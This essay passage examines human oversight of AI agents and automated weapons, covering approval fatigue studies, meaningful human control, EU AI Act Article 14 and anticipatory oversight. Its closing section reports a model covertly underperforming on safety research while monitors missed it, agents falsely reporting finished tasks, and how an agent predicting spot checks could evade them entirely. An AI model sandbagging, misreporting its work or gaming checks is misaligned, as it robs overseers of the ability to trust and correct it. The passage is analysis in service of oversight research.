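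Reviewing code afterwards is difficult because the developer lacks the understanding that comes from writing it. One participant spent "quite a bit of time" understanding a program in order to change something like a font size. This resembles the loss of awareness that Bainbridge described in plant operators, and it affects even people who still know how to program. Developers also felt they had to review the code again after every correction, since the agent might have changed something else.

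To cope, the developers used four shortcuts. Some treated the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it had done. Many took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. They skimmed the agent's summaries and explanations for anything odd. When a library or programming language was new to them, they tended to trust the agent. One developer who had known Go for about a month shipped a feature in it, saying that the lines "looked legit". Another gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed.

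Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations to systems that produce more than anyone can read. Some of them are sensible under the checking rule. One participant let agents "run wild" on prototypes, where a mistake does little harm, while another read every line of code destined for a larger system. Trusting the agent with code in an unfamiliar language is harder to defend. The developer checks less because checking would require learning the language first, but the risk is no lower. Tests are also weak evidence if the agent wrote them, since it can misunderstand the task in the same way in both the code and the tests, and a second agent can make the same mistake.

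The interviews don't show how many errors participants missed because of the shortcuts. Twelve of the 17 participants worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and all of them described agents from mid-2025, when they were delegating relatively small tasks.

### Approval fatigue

An agent can instead ask for permission before each action, but people then usually stop paying close attention to what they are approving, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls *approval fatigue*. Users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, accepted 93 percent of its permission requests. In later Anthropic data, which *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* summarizes, they accepted 97 percent of requests to run a single command but rejected 39 percent of plans for multi-step work.

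Moray's objection applies here too. If 97 percent of the commands are harmless, a perfectly attentive user will approve 97 percent of them. The figure for plans doesn't show that people are good at finding dangerous ones either, because a user may reject a plan for being too elaborate or for solving the wrong problem. Measuring attention requires knowing which requests the user should have refused.

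Anthropic tested whether people would block a dangerous command that appeared among routine requests. While 1,053 paid professional testers worked on tasks in isolated environments, the researchers replaced a routine request with a plainly dangerous command partway through the session. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, blocked it. An automatic classifier blocked 89 percent of the commands, so most were recognizable as dangerous. About 17 percent of testers blocked the command early in a session, but only 5 percent did after more than 50 requests.

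The overall figure may exaggerate the problem, since a tester in a disposable environment has little to lose by approving. Anthropic also published the results as it prepared to make the classifier the default, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly. Low stakes can't explain the decline, since they were presumably as low at the start of the session as at the end. But the decline may partly reflect which testers got through more than 50 requests, as they may have been quick to click from the beginning.

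Fatigue also changes the calculation in the checking rule, which assumed that a look always finds the failure. In the example with the 10,000-minute loss, a one-minute look that catches 17 percent of failures is still worthwhile because it saves 1.7 minutes on average, but one that catches only 5 percent saves half a minute, less than it takes. An approval request that was worth making at the start of a session can therefore take more time than it saves by the end.

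Evidence from ordinary work is less clear. *Habituation at the Gate*, a 2026 study summarized in the same article, covered more than 11,000 reviews of code written by AI agents. As reviewers used the agents for longer, they approved code at a rate 14.5 percentage points higher and wrote 22 percent fewer comments on it. They may have become careless, but they may also have learned to give the agents clearer instructions or more suitable tasks.

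Anthropic's earlier study of its users, from February 2026, suggests that some of them supervise differently as they gain experience. According to the summary on jc-aiwiki, the use of automatic approval rose from 20 percent among new users to over 40 percent among those with at least 750 sessions. The rate at which users interrupted the agent also rose over a similar range of experience, from 5 percent to about 9 percent. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* adds that experienced users step in when something seems unusual. They may have moved from approving each step to monitoring and intervening. Anthropic acknowledges, in the text reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), that part of the change may be due to settings, because Claude Code required manual approval by default and people who wanted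 the agent to be more independent had to switch it off. The figures don't show whether the interruptions caught the mistakes that mattered.

### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that the problem goes beyond approval fatigue. It says that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that people who supervise agents for long periods lose the judgment and expertise that supervision requires. It also describes a possible feedback loop in which a tired user approves a confident, easily skimmed summary, the developer treats the approval as a sign of success in training, and the next version of the agent produces more such summaries.

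The evidence for their position paper is uneven. Anthropic's test measured a decline in attention within a single session among people supervising an agent. The claim that supervisors lose their expertise over months or years rests mainly on Bainbridge's argument and on studies of other kinds of automation and AI use, including early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. None of this work measured whether developers who supervise agents become worse at finding bugs. The slogan also implies that overseeing causes the loss of expertise, whereas Bainbridge attributed it to lack of practice. A developer who reviews an agent's code but still writes code every day might keep the skill.

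Aviation and process plants are imperfect analogies for overseeing AI coding agents. A pilot who loses track of what the aircraft is doing may have only seconds to recover, while a developer can usually discard an agent's faulty change unless the agent made it in a live database.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that users of a search engine evaluate results, whereas users of an agent authorize actions within a plan already under way. They also argue that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. Experienced users do interrupt agents more often, which gives the objection some support but does not yet show that they are better at catching errors.

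Mitchell and colleagues propose remedies for different causes of failure. To reduce fatigue, an agent can submit each completed unit of work for review as a batch, asking for separate approval only before consequential actions. Organizations can add breaks and rotate people between tasks. To counter automation bias, reviewers can record their own decision before they see the agent's recommendation. Regular work without AI maintains skill. They would also remove output targets that penalize careful checking, and assign the review to someone who doesn't benefit from approval. Mitchell and colleagues compiled these measures from earlier research and added some of their own, but they did not test the combination on people supervising agents. They also acknowledge early evidence that users may dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance.

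They also propose planting known errors in an agent's work to see whether the reviewer catches them, and giving those who don't a break or retraining. Bainbridge had considered a similar idea for keeping operators alert, but thought artificially increasing the computer's failure rate would be a mistake because operators would stop trusting the system. An organization could limit that loss of trust by revealing each planted error as soon as the reviewer has responded. Mitchell and colleagues worry more that employers could use the results to rate their staff, and that reviewers might then learn to look for planted errors instead of real ones.

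## Human-on-the-loop and meaningful human control of AI

A soldier who approves the wrong target cannot repair the damage, as a developer who approves a bad command often can. Campaigners, armed forces and diplomats have argued for years about how closely people must supervise a weapon that chooses its own targets, and lawmakers now apply some of the same ideas to AI in general.

### In, on and out of the loop

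In *Losing Humanity* (2012), Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. They sorted robotic weapons into three groups:

- A *human-in-the-loop* weapon selects targets and uses force only on a person's command.
- A *human-on-the-loop* weapon selects targets and fires by itself, while an operator who can override it watches.
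- A *human-out-of-the-loop* weapon selects targets and fires without any human input.

Human Rights Watch also counts an on-the-loop weapon as fully autonomous if the human supervision is too limited to matter. Two identical weapons can therefore be classified differently if one crew has a minute to react and the other has a second.

These terms fit the ten levels of automation only loosely. A person is in the loop at every level up to 5, whether they pick from a full list of targets or press a button to accept the only one on the screen. Some uses of "in the loop" are looser still. ICIP's *Losing control of our humanity* gives the example of a person who programs a weapon for a mission, after which nobody may approve anything. The clearest case of a person on the loop is level 6, where they have limited time to veto. At level 7 the weapon fires and then reports, so the operator is too late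 to stop the first shot but may be able to stop the second. Levels 7 to 9 differ in what the machine tells people afterwards, a difference the loop terms don't capture.

### Sharkey's levels for weapons

Noel Sharkey, a professor of artificial intelligence and robotics at the University of Sheffield, used research on supervisory control to judge which forms of human control are good enough for weapons. The book chapter *Staying in the loop* (Sharkey, 2016) gives the full analysis. *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (Sharkey, 2018), written on behalf of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a campaign group, condenses it for diplomats. The table compares Sharkey's five levels with the older scale.

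| Sharkey's level | Nearest of the ten levels | Loop term | Sharkey's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack | 1 | In | Ideal |
| 2. A program lists targets and a person chooses | 2–3 | In | Acceptable if the person really deliberates |
| 3. A program selects a target and a person must approve | 4–5 | In | Unacceptable |
| 4. A program selects a target and a person has limited time to veto | 6 | On | Unacceptable |
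| 5. A program selects a target and attacks | 7–10 | Out | Unacceptable |

Sharkey rejects level 3, even though a person approves every attack, because people judge quickly and automatically unless they have the time and attention to reason slowly. Quick judgment tends to accept suggestions, suppress doubt and ignore missing evidence. For example, an operator might mistake a man firing a rifle for a fighter unless they look around and see the wolf attacking his goats. Sharkey also cites an experiment by Mary Cummings on an interface for supervising Tomahawk missiles in flight. When the computer's recommendation was wrong, operators who only had to approve it were significantly less accurate.

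At level 4, the attack goes ahead even if the operator does nothing. Sharkey argues that this undermines the presumptions in the laws of war that protect civilians, because doubt no longer stops the attack.

The Tomahawk result shows that approval works badly when the computer is wrong. It doesn't show that approval leads to more mistakes overall, because that also depends on how often the computer is right and how often people choosing alone would be wrong. The levels are only a rough guide to how carefully someone can deliberate. Someone with an hour to examine one proposed target can think harder than someone with ten seconds to choose among six. Sharkey's closing list of conditions is more useful here because it applies at any level. The commander or operator should understand the target area at the time of the attack, be able to notice and react to changes, take an active mental part,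 have enough time to deliberate, and have a quick way to call off the attack.

### The American standard

The US Department of Defense adopted a more flexible rule in Directive 3000.09, issued in November 2012 and revised in 2023. The directive requires weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Human Rights Watch (2013) found that the directive's term "autonomous weapon system" covers weapons both with and without human supervision.

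The case for the directive is that people can exercise judgment before a weapon selects a target. A captain who decides when to switch on a ship's missile defenses and what they may shoot at has made the important decisions, even if nobody approves each shot. The right amount of later supervision depends on the weapon, the surroundings and the time available, so a single level for all weapons would be too strict for some and too lax for others.

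Critics object that "appropriate" sets no minimum. ICRAC's *The rational approach to the inhumanity of automating death by machines* treats the directive as clearance to develop weapons that select and attack targets without further intervention. As a compromise between the two positions, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) propose rules that set the legally required level of control for each use according to the weapon's mission, location and way of working. They also change Sharkey's level 4 to supervision by a person who can override the program's choices and abort the attack, without mentioning a time limit. Their approach allows for differences between weapons without leaving each army to decide what is appropriate, although states would still have to agree on the rules.

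### The Patriot accidents

During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, American Patriot air-defense missiles shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. Sharkey presents these accidents as the kind of error that results when operators have little time to veto an attack.

*The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a US Army Research Laboratory report, gives a somewhat different explanation. Early air-defense crews fired guns at whatever threatened them. As targets became faster and each missile more expensive, computers took over more of the decisions about what to shoot and with which weapon. In both Gulf wars, Patriot successfully engaged ballistic missiles in a fully automatic mode that operators only monitored, but it also made what the report calls an unacceptable number of attacks on friendly forces, especially in 2003.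 The report attributes these attacks to the system misclassifying tracks, the moving objects its radar was following.

If the machine made the first error, the operators failed to catch it. Time pressure would make that failure more likely, but more time would help only if they had another way to find out that the "missile" was an aircraft. Patriot also had a semi-automatic mode, but a wrong label can mislead an operator who must approve a shot as easily as one who may veto it. The accidents are therefore better evidence against relying on supervisors whose only information comes from the machine than against the veto in particular.

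Hawley and colleagues warned that supervising automation is a different job from operating a weapon, and that nobody understood well what it involved or how to train people for it. They expected the usual losses of awareness and skill, but did not recommend a return to manual control, because modern threats arrive too fast. Sharkey's ideal may be impossible against a ballistic missile. One could allow more automation against missiles than against people, but the Tornado crew died because the system could not reliably distinguish a missile from a crewed aircraft.

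AI agents could make military supervision harder. In June 2026 the US Department of War launched Agent Network, which will use agents to search intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders. This looks like Sharkey's level 2 because a commander chooses, but the agents influence the choice by filtering the options. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) argue that an operator's presence alone does not establish oversight. Agents that adapt and delegate work to other agents are harder to understand and leave less time to intervene. Richard and colleagues did not assess how well people can supervise such systems, because that would require experiments with human operators.

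### What the UN conference agreed

Governments have discussed lethal autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on weapons that may cause excessive or indiscriminate harm. A December 2025 draft from the convention's expert group, *Rolling Text* (CCW GGE on LAWS, 2025), called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The phrase combines the American word "judgment" with the campaigners' word "control", and "context-appropriate" leaves much of the disagreement unresolved. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. In another transcript, Turkey says that the references to control should not require constant direct control of a weapon.

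A week-long conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed starting negotiations on a rulebook, without success. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026) reports, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The conference left open whether any eventual rules will be binding. Because the convention works by consensus, a single country can block a stronger text.

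### Tracking and tracing

Days before the conference ended, the International Committee of the Red Cross's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) urged states to preserve "meaningful human control". "Meaningful" needs a definition as much as "appropriate" does. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for such control in 2018, and *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) restates them.

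*Tracking* means that the system's behavior responds to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, so that if those reasons were different, the system would behave differently. *Tracing* means that at least one person involved in designing or operating the system understands what it can do and is in a position to take moral responsibility for it.

Giving a person a stop button may satisfy neither the tracking condition nor the tracing condition. Suppose an air-defense system labels a friendly aircraft as a missile, and the operator has ten seconds to stop the launch. The army has a reason to spare friendly aircraft, but the system responds as it would to a real missile, so its behavior does not track that reason. The operator could correct this by stopping the launch, but only if they learn in time that the aircraft is friendly. Tracing also fails if the operator does not understand how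 the system labels objects and the engineers who do understand it did not know how the army would use it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that poor oversight creates an illusion of control when people have responsibility but no power to prevent harm.

Meaningful human control doesn't require a stop button either. Nobody can stop an airbag during a crash, but it responds to the reason people installed it, and engineers who understand it can answer for how it works. An airbag that also stays folded when it detects a small child in the seat tracks another reason.

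Tracking is harder to judge when people's reasons operate over different lengths of time. Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio distinguish *proximal* reasons, such as the intention to brake now, from *distal* ones, such as a plan to get home safely rather than quickly. A self-driving car can respond well to every pedestrian and junction and still drive against the plan.

Researchers also disagree about which reasons count. Herman Veluwenkamp argues that they must be good reasons, not just whatever motivates the person in charge. Otherwise a weapon that carried out a war criminal's wishes would count as being under meaningful human control. But some good reasons apply to everyone, so a system's response to them does not show who controls it. Baum and colleagues answer that people's roles give them particular duties, such as a teacher's towards students, and that the system should track the duties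 of the person it works for. This approach works best when one person clearly has the relevant role.

### What EU law asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act excludes systems used only for military purposes, but Article 14 requires effective human oversight of high-risk AI, which includes many systems used in hiring and credit scoring. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. Its provider must design it so that the people who oversee it can, where appropriate:

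- understand its abilities and limits, and watch for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output;
- intervene or bring it safely to a halt.

Article 26 requires the deployer, the organization that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties for high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

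Article 14 requires much more than a stop button. Its weakest part is the clause on automation bias, because awareness alone does little to correct the bias. Parasuraman and Manzey found that instructions do not prevent it, so a provider could put a warning on every screen without making anyone better at spotting wrong answers.

### Rules beforehand and inspection afterwards

The loop terms and the stop button rest on the assumption that there is a moment when a person can usefully step in. Baum and colleagues argue that AI agents often provide no such moment. Their example is a research-group leader whose agent sorts email, drafts replies and arranges meetings, handling dozens of items an hour. A leader who checked every item would save little work by using the agent.

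They also describe a failure that checking every action would miss. The agent has a good reason each time it declines a meeting, either because the slot is full or because the topic is minor. Over a week, however, most of the refusals go to students, because students ask at short notice. The leader, who considers supervising students a central duty, would have accepted each refusal individually but rejects the pattern. A review of the weekly totals might reveal the pattern, but only after the students have missed their meetings.

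Baum and colleagues therefore want to add what they call *anticipatory* oversight. Of Sheridan's five functions, planning and teaching happen before the agent acts, and learning happens afterwards. They would shift most of the supervisor's effort to these three, since monitoring and intervening limit the agent's independence. Before the agent starts, the leader writes a "normative agenda" that sets out the agent's purposes, what it may and may not do, the values it should weigh when the rules don't settle a case, and when it must ask a person. Afterwards, the leader inspects what the agent did, looks for patterns, and revises the agenda. In the example, the next version might give student meetings priority and forbid the agent to send unpublished manuscripts without permission.

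Developers in the coding-agent studies already do something similar. Baum and colleagues give a philosophical argument but no experiment, so their approach is as untested as the developers' habits. Their case against constant monitoring is convincing, but a supervisor can also monitor selectively. They accept this, since the agenda's conditions for asking a person restore real-time control where it matters. Inspection also comes too late to undo some harms, such as a rival reading a confidential manuscript, so the leader has to foresee that case and write a rule for it.

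The approach works only if people can write the agenda as reasons with exceptions, compare the agent's actions with it, and change it quickly. Baum and colleagues match these requirements to Article 14's provisions on understanding, interpreting, overriding and stopping a system. They leave out automation bias, although a reviewer who reads an agent's explanation of its work is exposed to it.

### Objections and replies

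Baum and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal could create an illusion of control. An organization can write an agenda, keep logs and hold monthly reviews without changing anything the agent does. They reply that a real agenda contains reasons someone can question, that real inspection looks at patterns of behavior, and that the person in charge remains answerable even if the paperwork is in order. They concede that none of this prevents the illusion, but say it makes it easier to identify. This modest reply depends on someone outside the organization having access to the records and the standing to complain.

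Another objection is that the leader is not answerable when the agent causes a harm that nobody could foresee. David Shoemaker holds that people are answerable only if they had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against what they did, and in this case the leader had none. Baum and colleagues reply that the leader could have taken precautions against that type of harm when writing the agenda. The leader therefore owes an explanation even when not at fault, but does not necessarily deserve blame or owe compensation. Critics might say this makes responsibility a matter of luck, since one person's agenda happens to cover the case that arises and another's does not. The reply is that both must answer for the result, but someone who could not reasonably have foreseen the case has an excuse. This settles who must explain a harm, which helps the person harmed, but it does not make the harm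 less likely.

The proposal also demands a lot of the supervisor, who has to keep inspecting and revising, and Baum and colleagues say that organizations must provide the time and tools for this. The proposal covers only one person in charge of one or more agents, and they leave agents that answer to more than one person for later work. They accept that present systems may not meet their requirements, and argue that organizations should then postpone high-risk uses instead of lowering the standard.

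### When the machine conceals

Sheridan's subordinate machine may fail, but it does not hide its failures from the supervisor. Bainbridge's controller could mask a slow leak by compensating for it, but it did so whether or not anyone was checking. An AI agent can write the report that its supervisor reads, and may behave differently if it can tell when someone is checking. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its models had covertly underperformed on some safety research, and that its monitors had mostly missed the underperformance.

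Concealment undermines the arithmetic of spot checks. If each check finds any fault in the work it covers, then

chance of finding at least one fault = 1 − (1 − share of work checked)^(number of faults).

If 20 pieces of an agent's work are faulty and a supervisor checks a random 10 percent of the work, the chance of finding at least one faulty piece is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88 percent. If the agent can predict which pieces the supervisor will check and does only those properly, the chance is zero.

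Concealment is also a problem for Baum and colleagues, because inspection relies partly on logs and justifications that the agent produces. They acknowledge that an agent's dispositions may diverge from its agenda, and they cite tests in which agents reported finishing tasks they had not finished. Investigators could check those reports against the state of the computer. It is harder to detect when research fails because the agent did not really try, since the failure can look just like one caused by the difficulty of the research.
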